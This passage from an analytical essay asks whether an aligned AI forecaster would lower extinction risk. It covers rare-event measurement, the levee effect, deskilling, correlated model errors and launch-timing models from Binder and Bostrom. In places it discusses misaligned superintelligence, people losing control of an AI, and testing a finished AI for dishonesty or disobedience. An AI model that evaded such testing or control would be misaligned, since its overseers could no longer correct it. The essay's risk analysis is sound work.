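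Scoring forecasts doesn't solve this problem because, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, different very small probabilities get nearly the same score. After a year without a catastrophe, the Brier scores for forecasts of 0.1% and 1% differ by only about 0.0001. The gap between the superforecasters' and Polymarket's scores on the Senate races was 150 times as large.

We can't measure the miss rate directly either. An AI would have to catch 29 threats in a row before we could be 95% confident that it missed fewer than 10%. In the invented baseline used earlier, with one threat every fifty years, this would take 1,450 years.

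Those numbers are counts of opportunities for the event to happen, which can come from more than one place. If 3,000 towns each had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of a certain kind of flood each year, a single year would give as much evidence as 3,000 years in one town. This is why weather researchers can study so many local records from 2022 alone. Neighbouring places often share the same heatwave, though, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent places would. Researchers can't combine evidence from separate places in this way for a catastrophe that affects all of humanity, because it would affect them all together.

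Researchers could also pool many different questions to which an AI assigns a chance of about one in 1,000. If 30 of 3,000 such events happened, when about three were expected, its probabilities would clearly be too low. Dominus notes that half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so researchers would have plenty of questions to pool. But most of these concern familiar things, such as candidates with almost no chance of winning, and an AI could be very reliable on those and still be wrong about a new kind of virus.

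### Simulations, past surprises and near misses

Simulations can supply rare events that are missing from the historical record. Researchers can replay the strategy game Freeciv from the same point as many times as they like to see how often an empire collapses and whether a different decision would have saved it. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is using the game to test conditional and causal forecasts for this reason. An AI that foresaw rare collapses in thousands of games would have passed a test that can't be run in the real world, but the game has fixed rules, while new weapons and new kinds of accident keep appearing in the real world.

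Weather researchers can simulate realistic disasters. In *Gray Swan Factory* (2026), Hakim and Agrawal started with Hurricane Fiona, which travelled north over the Atlantic in 2022, and searched for small changes to the starting conditions that would make it hit the East Coast of the United States, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. They found a storm with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's, and similar possibilities for four other hurricanes. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) uses rare-event sampling, which saves computing time by concentrating on simulations that seem to be heading towards an extreme.

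Emergency planners can use storms like these to prepare, and researchers can use them to test other forecasters, but the test is only as good as the model that produced the storm. If an AI weather model generates the storm and a similar model forecasts it, the forecast may match the storm because both models make the same mistake. Researchers can check a simulated hurricane against the laws of physics, but they can't check a simulated government's response to a new bioweapon that way.

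Researchers could also test AI systems on past surprises. For example, they could train an AI only on text from before 1939 and ask it about the dangers of uranium, much as Sun and colleagues left strong storms out of their model's training data. The test would have to include feared dangers that never arrived, or an AI that always predicted disaster would get a perfect score. There are also few real surprises to use, and anyone choosing them already knows how each one turned out.

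Near misses are more common than catastrophes, so an AI has more chances to show its skill by warning of small outbreaks, laboratory accidents or military alerts. But near misses are less helpful for estimating the risk of catastrophe itself. If there have been 20 nuclear near misses in the 81 years since 1945, and none led to nuclear war, the chance that a near miss leads to war could still be as high as 14% by the same 95% standard. The yearly risk of nuclear war could then be as high as 3.4%, barely below the 3.6% upper limit on yearly extinction risk calculated from survival alone over the same period.

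We can learn more from near misses if we can work out how close each one came to a launch. For example, three independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would let only one near miss in 1,000 become a launch, far below the 14% that we can't rule out from the count alone. Engineers can test safeguards separately without waiting for a war, and an AI could help them find single faults that would disable several at once. The estimate would still leave out any route to war missing from the analysis.

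## What happens when everyone relies on the same forecaster

Even if researchers could measure an AI's miss rate exactly, they would still need to know how people behave once they trust it. A more accurate forecaster's rare misses can do more harm, because people take more risks, stop checking for themselves, or all make the same mistake at once. This reliance can make a miss more damaging even if the AI never changes, whereas in the climbing argument late failures are worse because the AI is more powerful by then.

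### Building behind the levee

A levee is an embankment that keeps a river off the land beside it. Suppose a town without one floods every 10 years on average, and each flood costs $10 million, or $1 million a year. The town then builds a levee that stops every flood except a very large one that comes once in 100 years on average. If that flood also cost $10 million, the average loss would fall to $100,000 a year. But the land behind the levee now looks safe, so people build houses and factories there, and the large flood costs $150 million when it comes. The average loss is then $1.5 million a year, 50% more than before the levee.

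This levee makes floods ten times rarer, so it lowers the average loss as long as the damage from each flood rises less than tenfold. The average loss doesn't include what people gain from using the land. If the town gains at least $500,000 a year from having the new buildings there instead of elsewhere, that gain offsets the extra flood losses.

Researchers call the extra building the levee effect. In *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* (2023), Ding, Lin and colleagues measured it in the United States using records of thousands of levees and about 70 years of annual land-use data. They compared urban growth on the protected land with growth in the surrounding counties, before and after each levee was built. Growth accelerated more on the protected land, especially in central and western states, although it slowed in some counties.

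*A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) estimates that new levees raised the rate of residential development by more than 50% compared with unprotected areas, an effect that faded but lasted for decades. Even this increase may be far too small to cancel a levee's benefit. If the number of houses grew by 3% a year with the levee instead of 2% without it, after fifty years there would be about 1.6 times as many houses as without it. The levee would still lower the average loss if it prevented more than about 39% of the damage.

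*When risk reduction backfires* (Fusinato, Kobiyama and de Brito, 2026) reviews 56 studies of the levee effect and of a broader "safe development paradox", in which any kind of protection can raise risk by making people feel too safe. About 70% found conclusive evidence of one or the other, and only 5% found that it was absent or that something had reduced it. But 43% measured only how many people or buildings were in danger, which Fusinato and colleagues warn can't confirm the effect, because residents may also have become better prepared. Researchers may also choose places where they already suspect the effect, so we can't infer from the 70% how common it is.

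The record of European floods is more encouraging. In *Attribution of flood impacts shows strong benefits of adaptation in Europe*, Paprotny, Tilloy and colleagues (2025) reconstructed 1,729 floods between 1950 and 2020 and estimated how much harm each would have done if a single factor, such as the size of the economy, had stayed at its 1950 level. Economic growth raised losses by 270%, but lower vulnerability, meaning that a flood destroyed a smaller share of what it reached, cut them by 63%. Between the 1950s and the 2010s, deaths fell nearly fivefold. Losses almost doubled in euros but fell by about two-thirds relative to the size of the economy.

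Paprotny and colleagues attribute the lower vulnerability partly to early warnings, though they don't separate the effect of warnings from that of better buildings and emergency services. Their study shows that people can reduce the harm from floods while putting much more in their path. It doesn't refute the levee effect, since it doesn't compare land behind levees with other land. The lead author says in the University of Potsdam's *70 years of data show adaptation reducing Europe's flood losses* (2025) that progress has been slower in the past 20 years.

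People who trusted an AI to warn them of epidemics might open more laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, or keep smaller stocks of vaccine. Greater exposure could turn a disaster that some people would have survived into one that kills everyone, for instance if remote communities had stopped growing their own food because an AI made deliveries reliable. It can't increase the death toll of a disaster that would have killed everyone anyway.

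### Losing the habit of checking

People who stop looking for dangers lose the benefit of a second check. But if the AI alone misses 2% of threats and people alone would miss 10%, relying on the AI is still safer than relying on people. So as long as the AI keeps working and the number of threats stays the same, complacency can't raise the miss rate above the 10% baseline.

The danger is greater if the AI stops working. If people who are out of practice would miss 90% of threats, the overall miss rate passes 10% once the AI is unavailable about 9% of the time. Ordinary breakdowns would probably be much rarer than that, but an attacker could disable the AI and then strike.

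Controlled experiments confirm that people who lose AI help can do worse than people who never had it. In one of the experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), some participants worked on reading-comprehension problems with an AI assistant and others worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI and compared the two groups on the last three problems. The 85 people who had used the AI solved 76% on average and skipped more problems than the 83 who had not, who solved 89%. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), which credits the work to Liu and colleagues, reports a similar gap on fraction problems, 57% against 73%, when the AI disappeared without warning.

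Participants were assigned to the groups at random, so the AI very likely caused the difference. But part of the gap may come from the extra practice the group without AI had at solving the problems alone. The experiments also used school-style problems, so they don't show whether an epidemiologist would lose skill over several years.

The evidence on experienced professionals is weaker. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study of 19 doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the doctors' detection rate in examinations without the AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Critics replied that the number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly, and that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. The lower detection rate could therefore reflect lost skill or a change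 in patients.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a better test. Researchers would give a checking tool to teams in random order, plant errors in some of their work, and occasionally take the tool away. They would also give extra training to randomly chosen teams to find out whether practice prevents a decline in their ability to check work. The proposed experiment has no results yet.

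People often do better while they have the AI. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a research survey, cites an experiment in which an AI assistant improved people's forecasts even when the researchers had instructed it to be overconfident. This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' results, since people can benefit from help and still do badly without it.

### Everyone wrong at once

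In a hypothetical example, five countries watch for the same global danger, and a warning from any one of them would be enough to stop it.

| Who is watching | Chance that a given country misses the danger | Chance that all five miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate analysts with independent errors | 10% | 0.001% |
| Separate analysts who share some blind spots | 10% | 3% |
| One AI that all five countries use | 2% | 2% |

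The AI makes each country five times less likely to miss a danger. But if the analysts' errors were independent, replacing them with the AI would make it 2,000 times more likely that nobody gives a warning. In the second row, the analysts share blind spots, and 3% of dangers are ones that none of them would notice. The AI then lowers the chance that nobody gives a warning from 3% to 2%. The 10% miss rate in the baseline used throughout is the share of threats that everybody misses, so it already accounts for shared blind spots.

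The countries could use five different AIs, but these might have similar faults. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong give the same wrong answer. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had chosen among the wrong answers at random. With another 12,032 questions and 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This is worrying because people will probably want to rely on the most accurate models.

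Random choice is a low baseline for agreement between models. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two people who were both wrong would also agree more often than chance. But the overlap still has practical effects. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been random and independent. Some of the 20% were presumably unsuitable, so not every shared rejection was an error.

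Forecasts show a similar overlap. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 questions from Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, without web search. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. If *n* forecasters have equally large errors with correlation ρ, averaging their forecasts reduces random error as much as averaging this many independent ones:

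***n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)**

At a correlation of 0.77 between their errors, three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be worth only 1.3. Spiro cites earlier research that puts the correlation between people's errors at 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, a very large crowd would be worth five independent forecasters.

This comparison probably exaggerates how much the models' blind spots overlap. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so a surprising outcome pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. Two forecasters who always answer 50% have perfectly correlated errors, even if neither copied the other. A fair comparison with people would require the correlation between individual people's errors on the same 568 questions.

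Spiro also found some evidence that people and AI share biases. On technology questions resolved before ChatGPT's release, both the models and the Metaculus community gave probabilities about 25 percentage points too high on average. The correlation between their biases across subjects was 0.87, but there were only five subjects, and the similarity disappeared on later questions. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. If so, people who switch to AI may keep many of their old biases and lose the occasional dissenter who would have noticed them.

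Spiro tested whether Metaculus forecasters began to follow AI after ChatGPT appeared, and found no clear effect. But the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it measured, so AI may well have influenced some forecasters.

### Do different AIs help?

Two studies have tested whether combining AIs with different errors improves ordinary forecasts. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among five models, using 113 questions from Metaculus. The best combination included four of the models. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Grok 4 was only the third-best model on its own, but its forecasts were more distinctive. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered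 the score by less than 0.1, because their forecasts were so similar that one could replace the other. Aitchison and colleagues chose the best combination on the same questions they used to score it, which tends to exaggerate the gain.

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, avoided this problem by weighting 15 models based on 160 older questions, then testing the combination on 94 newer questions. The weighted combination had a Brier score of 0.241, compared with 0.313 for a simple average. Models whose errors differed from the others' tended to get more weight, while accuracy made almost no difference to a model's weight. However, always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so even the weighted combination did only slightly better than an uninformed guess.

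Neither study tested warnings of catastrophes. Averaging may be the wrong method for these. If four systems put the chance of a disaster at 1% and a fifth puts it at 60%, the average is about 13%. The fifth system may have noticed something the others missed. People would learn more by investigating its reasons than by averaging, though they would also have to investigate many false alarms.

### A fragile world

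In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim argues that useful technologies that are harmless individually can be dangerous together, because people come to need all of them at once. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, by contrast, is mainly about inventions that are dangerous in themselves. Manheim hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, civilization will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

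Manheim's simplest model is a system that fails if any of its parts does. Small risks add up across the parts, much as yearly risks of ruin add up over time. With 100 parts that each have an independent 1% chance of failing in a year, the system has a 63% chance of failing. Real systems often have spare parts and substitutes, but Manheim thinks competition encourages firms to save money by keeping fewer of them. An old family farm needed a blacksmith and draft animals, and when something went wrong it could often borrow from its neighbours. A modern farm may need satellites, computer chips and remote servers, and if the servers fail, the neighbours may lose them too, so they may be unable to help. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that their suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from the same factory, which had shut down.

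Manheim says such failures can bring down civilization only if people can't return to simpler methods. The failures must also be rare enough for very complex systems to develop between them, and must either spread between systems or have a common cause. A world that relied on one AI forecaster could meet all these conditions. People out of practice at forecasting couldn't easily take over, years of good forecasts would encourage them to depend on the AI more, and a single blind spot would affect everyone.

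Manheim isn't writing about AI forecasters, however, and he gives examples but doesn't estimate how likely collapse is. The studies of levees and AI assistance support parts of this story in other settings, but they don't show that the parts would combine to cause a collapse.

Better foresight could even make the hypothesis false. Manheim assumes that some weaknesses are too hard to find in advance, but he accepts that people could add backups where they needed them if failures became easy to anticipate. An aligned AI might have identified the reliance on one pigment factory before the tsunami. It might also foresee that people would depend on it too much, and advise them to practise without it or to make their own forecasts before seeing its answers.

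It is much less clear whether an AI could do this for its own blind spots, because it would be searching for them with the same faulty picture of the world. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* claims more generally that any system of government rests on a simplified model of reality and will eventually reach the model's limits. The essay doesn't address how soon that would happen or whether people would do better.

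None of the experiments described here tested an AI that tries to reduce people's dependence on it. Some evidence suggests that people can reduce their dependence themselves. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reviews research in which checking an AI's answers reduced complacency, though requiring a lot of checking can make people defer to the AI more. Ding and colleagues think American laws and regulations may have gradually reversed the levee effect.

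Food stores and other reserves could help even if nobody knew which kinds of catastrophe the AI would miss. But Manheim expects firms to invest too little in them, because a firm can lose no more than its own value, even if its failure ruins many others. An aligned AI could recommend larger reserves, but governments would probably have to pay for them.

A backup forecaster can be less accurate than the main one and still be useful, if it catches threats the main one misses. Suppose the main AI misses 2% of threats. Adding a second AI that is just as accurate, but misses 90% of the threats the first one misses, would only reduce the share that goes undetected to 1.8%. Adding human analysts who miss 10% of all threats, but only half of those the AI misses, would reduce it to 1%. So it could be worth paying people to keep watching for catastrophes long after an AI has become much better at it.

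## Which world counts as the world without the AI

Most of the calculations so far have compared the AI with a world much like today's, in which 0.02 threats arise each year and people miss 10% of them. But if people decide against building the AI, perhaps nobody will ever build one like it, or the same developers will build it thirty years later, or a less careful rival will build one first. People might also use weaker AI instead, which already forecasts many ordinary events about as well as the best human forecasters.

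The same AI can be safer than some of these worlds and more dangerous than others. Suppose launching it now carries a 10% risk of extinction but then cuts the yearly risk from 0.2% to 0.04%. Humanity would then have an 86% chance of surviving the century. The other figures in the table are also invented.

| World without the AI | What happens in it | Chance of surviving the century | Is launching now safer? |
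|---|---|---|---|
| No such AI ever | The yearly risk stays at 0.2% | 82% | Yes |
| The same AI in 30 years | Safety research cuts the launch risk to about 2% | 90% | No |
| A rival's AI now | The launch risk is 30%, and the yearly risk then falls to 0.04% | 67% | Yes |
| Weaker AI for forecasting and defence | The yearly risk falls to 0.1% | 90% | No |

Two people could agree on every fact about the AI and still disagree about whether to build it, because they expect different things to happen without it.

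### Who can choose which world

The original objection is that nobody should build the AI, so the comparison is with a world that never has one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares come close to this view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, though mainly because they expect superintelligence to be misaligned. They want a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. But Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, and that they suggest creating genetically engineered geniuses to help with the transition. If so, even they are comparing building AI now with building it much later.

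A world that never builds such an AI is realistic only if governments can enforce a ban everywhere and keep enforcing it. Bostrom worries that this would require a powerful system of control, which could become totalitarian. A weaker ban might leave development to secret programmes and the countries least willing to cooperate, which would produce the rival's AI from the table.

Delay is easier to arrange for months than for decades. A developer with a lead over its competitors can use some of it for extra precautions, but Bostrom puts any current lead at a few months. Two leading countries could also agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle. A thirty-year delay would need a much more durable agreement. Delay also might not make the launch safer. If hardware and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI could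 advance explosively once the pause ended, and people would have had less practice with weaker systems.

Developers who expect to be overtaken compare their AI with a rival's. In the example, suppose that holding back leads either to the safer launch in thirty years or to the rival's launch now. Launching immediately is then better if the chance of the rival's launch is above about 14%.

This argument has two weaknesses. It assumes that launching first stops the rival or protects everyone from the rival's AI. If the rival launches anyway, humanity has to survive both launches, and its chance of surviving the century falls to 61%, lower than if the rival had launched alone. Every developer can also make the same argument. If two companies each believe that their own launch risk is 10% and the other's is 30%, both have a reason to hurry, even though at least one of them is wrong.

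Weaker AI is the most realistic alternative for the near future, because people already have it. An AI that only helps forecast epidemics, find weaknesses in software or design vaccines might provide much of the protection people want from a superintelligence. However, Bostrom warns that specialized systems could also destabilize politics or spread the ability to make biological weapons. He thinks that if death rates change sharply around the time superintelligence becomes possible, they are more likely to rise than fall. In the table, weaker AI halves the share of threats people miss. If it also tripled the number of threats, the yearly risk would be 0.3% and the chance of surviving the century would be 74%, so launching the more powerful AI would again be safer.

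The right baseline depends partly on who is deciding. A single company can't choose a world in which nobody builds a superintelligence, so it has to consider what its rivals will do. Governments negotiating a treaty shouldn't take companies' behaviour as given, because the treaty is meant to change it. An argument for building the AI can therefore hold for a company but fail for a group of governments that could restrain every company.

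### How dangerous is the world without AI?

Natural extinction is the easiest part of the baseline to estimate. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) makes the earlier argument from humanity's survival more precise. It assumes our species is at least 200,000 years old. If the yearly risk of natural extinction were above one in 14,000, our ancestors would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. If the risk were above one in 87,000, their chance would have been less than one in ten. If we count the two million years since the genus *Homo* emerged, the same one-in-ten standard gives a limit of one in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% a century.

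Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much survivorship bias could distort these limits by modelling how long a species takes to become capable of studying its own history. In their simplest model, correcting for the bias changed the limits by less than a factor of two. The bias would be severe only if reaching that stage took a nearly fixed amount of time, which the researchers find implausible. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a research review, cites another reason for caution. Seth Baum warns that modern civilization may be fragile in ways that earlier societies were not, so natural disasters could now do more harm.

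The limits don't apply to dangers our ancestors never faced, such as nuclear war and engineered diseases, so people have to rely mostly on judgement to estimate these risks. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six, including one in ten from AI and one in thirty from engineered pandemics. Removing AI leaves a risk of about 7% over the century, or nearly 0.08% a year. Ord intends his figures only to be of the right order of magnitude, and they include permanent losses of humanity's potential as well as extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that other researchers consider his estimate for engineered pandemics too high.

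In his update *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) said that the risk from climate change was falling, thanks to progress on emissions and better evidence about how the climate responds to them. He thought the risk of nuclear war had risen since Russia invaded Ukraine.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced much lower estimates. The forecasts of AI extinction risk discussed earlier came from this tournament, but its 169 participants also considered other dangers. Hadshar gives the superforecasters' median estimates for the period up to 2100. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction includes a fall in the population to below 5,000.

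| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| All causes, asked separately | 9.05% | 1% |

Adding the extinction risks for the four causes other than AI gives 0.09%, or about 0.001% a year. Subtracting the AI figure from the separate estimate for all causes gives 0.62%, or about 0.008% a year. The two results can differ because medians don't have to add up, and participants may also have allowed for dangers not on the list. Ord's figure is about ten times the higher estimate and more than sixty times the lower one.

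The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was more than fifty times as likely as extinction by nuclear war. An AI that prevented nuclear wars could therefore save a great many lives while hardly changing the risk of extinction.

Experts were more pessimistic. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, including from AI. A reader pointed out that in a related survey of the public, people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the survey asked for odds instead of percentages. An institute staff member expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who were more used to thinking about such probabilities.

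Newer results haven't settled which group to trust. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but both badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance to the gold-medal performance that AI achieved at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

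### When to stop waiting

If the choice is between launching an AI now and launching it later, waiting exposes humanity to more background risk but gives safety researchers time to reduce the transition risk. Bostrom credits Binder (2021) with a minimal model of this trade-off, in which humanity becomes permanently safe if the launch succeeds and goes extinct if it fails. The aim in the model is to maximize the chance of becoming safe.

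Let *b* be the yearly background risk, *q* the transition risk if people launched today, and *r* the yearly rate at which safety research reduces it. If they launch after *t* years, humanity's chance of success is

**e^(−*bt*) × (1 − *q*e^(−*rt*))**

The chance of survival depends on both surviving until the launch and surviving the launch itself. Suppose that background risk is 0.1% a year, and that transition risk is 20% now and falls by 5% of its current level each year. The first year of safety research removes about one percentage point of transition risk, ten times the background risk of waiting that year. Later years remove less as the transition risk shrinks. Once it has fallen to about 2%, another year of research removes only 0.1 percentage points, which merely offsets the background risk, so further waiting no longer helps.

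| Launch after | Chance of surviving until then | Transition risk | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| 20 years | 98% | 7.4% | 90.8% |
| 46 years | 95.5% | 2.0% | 93.6% |
| 100 years | 90.5% | 0.1% | 90.4% |

The exact rule is to launch when the transition risk reaches *b*/(*b* + *r*), which happens here after about 46 years. Launching at any time between year 30 and year 70 is less than one percentage point worse than launching at the best date, while launching immediately is almost 14 points worse.

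Disagreement about the background risk has a larger effect. With the same transition risk and rate of safety progress, the best wait is about 52 years on Ord's figures, about 97 years on the superforecasters' higher figure for non-AI risk, and 135 years on their lower one. People should wait longer if the world without AI is less dangerous. The rate of safety progress also matters and is just as uncertain. If research reduced the transition risk by only 0.5% a year, the best choice at a background risk of 0.1% would be to wait about 37 years and then accept a risk of nearly 17%.

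Different people can also get different answers from the formula. A government that believed it had a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war might use that figure as its background risk. At 5% safety progress, it would accept a transition risk of about 17% and launch in less than four years. A new safety technique that cut everyone's transition risk from 20% to 15% could lead this government to launch immediately, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait decades.

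### If the AI still misses some catastrophes

Binder's model assumes that a successful launch ends all background risk, but an aligned AI with imperfect foresight would leave some of it. The following calculation extends the model for this comparison and isn't in Binder's work. It adapts a formula that Bostrom uses for individual lifespans to the survival of humanity.

Let *m* be the yearly chance that, after a successful launch, a missed catastrophe ends humanity. If *m* stays constant, humanity never becomes permanently safe, so the aim has to change. The extension maximizes the average number of years that humanity survives, and counts a distant year the same as a near one. Humanity would last 1/*b* years on average without a launch and 1/*m* years after a successful one. The best time to launch is when the transition risk has fallen to

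**(*b* − *m*)/(*b* + *r*)**

If *m* is zero, this is the same as Binder's rule. The table keeps the background risk at 0.1% and the transition risk at 20% now, falling by 5% a year.

| Yearly risk from missed catastrophes | Transition risk at the best launch date | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 46 years |
| 0.02% | 1.6% | 51 years |
| 0.05% | 1.0% | 60 years |
| 0.08% | 0.4% | 79 years |
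| 0.1% or more | None is low enough | Never launch |

An AI that halves the background risk is still worth launching, but only after people have made the launch very safe. As the yearly risk from catastrophes the AI misses approaches the background risk without the AI, the benefit shrinks, and so does the acceptable launch risk. If the two yearly risks are equal, launching the AI gains nothing even if the launch is perfectly safe, and does harm if the launch carries any risk.

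The extension therefore requires *m* to be less than *b*, meaning that the yearly risk must be lower with the AI than without it. Whether an AI meets this condition depends on the background risk as much as on the AI. An AI that left a yearly risk of 0.05% would meet it if the background risk were close to Ord's 0.08%. If the background risk were the superforecasters' 0.008%, the same AI would make extinction about six times as likely each year, and no amount of waiting would make the launch worthwhile.

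The extension also assumes that the background risk stays constant. People would have more reason to wait if they expected that risk to fall for other reasons, such as nuclear disarmament, and less if they expected new weapons to raise it.

### Counting ordinary deaths

Bostrom's results favour much shorter delays, mainly because he counts deaths from all causes. A yearly extinction risk of 0.1% amounts to eight million deaths a year on average, while ordinary causes kill about 62 million people a year. If an AI could cure most diseases and stop ageing, each year of delay would lead to many more deaths among people now alive than the extinction risk does. But from an impersonal point of view, ordinary deaths don't end humanity, because new generations replace the old ones. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on that view, even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk.

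In the model with ordinary deaths, Bostrom replaces *b* with a 2.5% yearly chance of dying, which gives people 40 more years on average, as in his go/no-go model, and *m* with the 0.07% yearly chance he expects after a successful launch. If safety research again cuts the transition risk by 5% a year, people should stop waiting once that risk falls to 32%. The risk in the example above starts at 20%, so the best wait falls from 46 years to none.

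A critic in *The go/no-go model is not meant to show*, an online exchange about Bostrom's paper, found this result hard to accept. If the transition risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best choice under the model is to launch while there is still a 32% chance that doing so kills everybody. The average person could then expect to live another 774 years.

The table gives some of Bostrom's best waiting times, before he allows for discounting or quality of life.

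| Transition risk now | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 99% | 35.5 years | 15.9 years | 4.9 years |

Waiting is often pointless if the risk falls very slowly, and a long wait is unnecessary if it falls very fast. The longest waits come when the initial risk is high and falls fairly slowly. People who value future years less should usually wait longer, since centuries of extra life are worth less to them. For example, a discount rate of 3% lengthens the justified wait from zero to 29 years when the initial risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year.

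Bostrom's 2.5% overstates how many people would die during a short delay. He chose a constant rate that gives the right average lifespan, but real deaths are concentrated in old age. About 0.8% of the world's population now dies each year, less than a third of his figure. That rate is a better guide for short delays, because the harm from waiting depends on who would die in the meantime. At a constant 0.8%, the acceptable transition risk in the 5% example is about 12%, and the best wait is about ten years. The wait would be somewhat shorter in practice because the people now alive would be getting older. These figures were also calculated for this comparison, and they don't change Bostrom's general conclusion, since ten years is still far less than 46.

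He also considers a pause after developers have built the AI but before they put it into wide use. He expects progress to be fastest then, because researchers could study the actual system. In one scenario, the transition risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years. Because the risk falls so quickly at first, it can be worth hurrying to build the AI to reach this stage sooner.

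These rates are assumptions, and they seem more plausible for bad goals than for missed catastrophes. Researchers could test a finished AI for dishonesty or disobedience thousands of times in a few months. They would need much longer to find out which once-in-a-thousand-years disaster it would fail to foresee. In Bostrom's model of safety testing, the tests are better at identifying terrible systems than at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% one.

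Bostrom examines how much medical progress without superintelligence could lengthen the wait, using an extreme case in which death rates fall to their post-launch level as soon as the AI is ready. In the scenario just described, an initial risk of 80% would then justify a pause of 18 years instead of about six. At a lower discount rate of 1.5%, the pause would be 34 years.

### Will the danger ever pass?

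Binder's model makes AI attractive partly because one successful launch protects humanity forever. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes this kind of assumption in *High risk, low reward*. According to Harris's summary of the paper, many arguments for reducing existential risk depend on the "time of perils" hypothesis. It holds that humanity is in a dangerous period of less than 50 centuries, after which the risk will stay below 1% a century.

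Thorstad starts with a simple model in which every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction. If the risk is 20% a century, humanity survives four more centuries on average. Removing all risk from the present century raises the average to five. If the risk is only 1%, doing so raises the average from 99 centuries to 100. In both cases, making the present century safe adds one century to humanity's expected future. That is a large benefit, but tiny compared with the millions of years that some people hope to secure.

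He considers three reasons to expect a lasting fall in risk and finds none of them convincing:

- Humanity may become wiser and so better able to handle its power. Thorstad thinks nobody has made this argument precise enough to support the hypothesis.
- Richer societies may spend more on safety, so that risk first rises with economic growth and then falls. Thorstad considers this the best argument, but he objects that the most worrying dangers come from technology and not from consumption, and that more spending might not control them.
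- People may settle other planets. This would help against an asteroid but probably not against engineered diseases or misaligned AI.

One reader of Harris's summary complained that Thorstad discusses advanced AI only in a footnote, although it is the main reason many people expect the danger to pass. Another defended leaving it out and called the idea that a godlike aligned AI would "fix everything forever" severely unproven, but agreed that it deserved more than a footnote. The complaint seems fair, since a superintelligence might prevent disasters in ways that greater wealth or a colony on Mars could not. But Thorstad's challenge still applies to anyone who relies on the AI. They need a reason to think it will keep working, that people won't lose control of it or switch it off, and that new technologies won't eventually create dangers it can't foresee.

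A small change to the earlier extension relaxes the assumption. Suppose the AI removes all of a 0.1% yearly background risk for *D* years, after which the risk returns to 0.1% permanently. Without the AI, humanity would last 1,000 years on average. A successful launch adds *D* years, so launching now lengthens humanity's expected future only if the transition risk is below *D*/(*D* + 1,000).

| How long the protection lasts | Highest transition risk worth taking now | Best wait if the risk is 20% and falls 5% a year |
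|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 9% | 94 years |
| 1,000 years | 50% | 60 years |
| Forever | 100% | 46 years |

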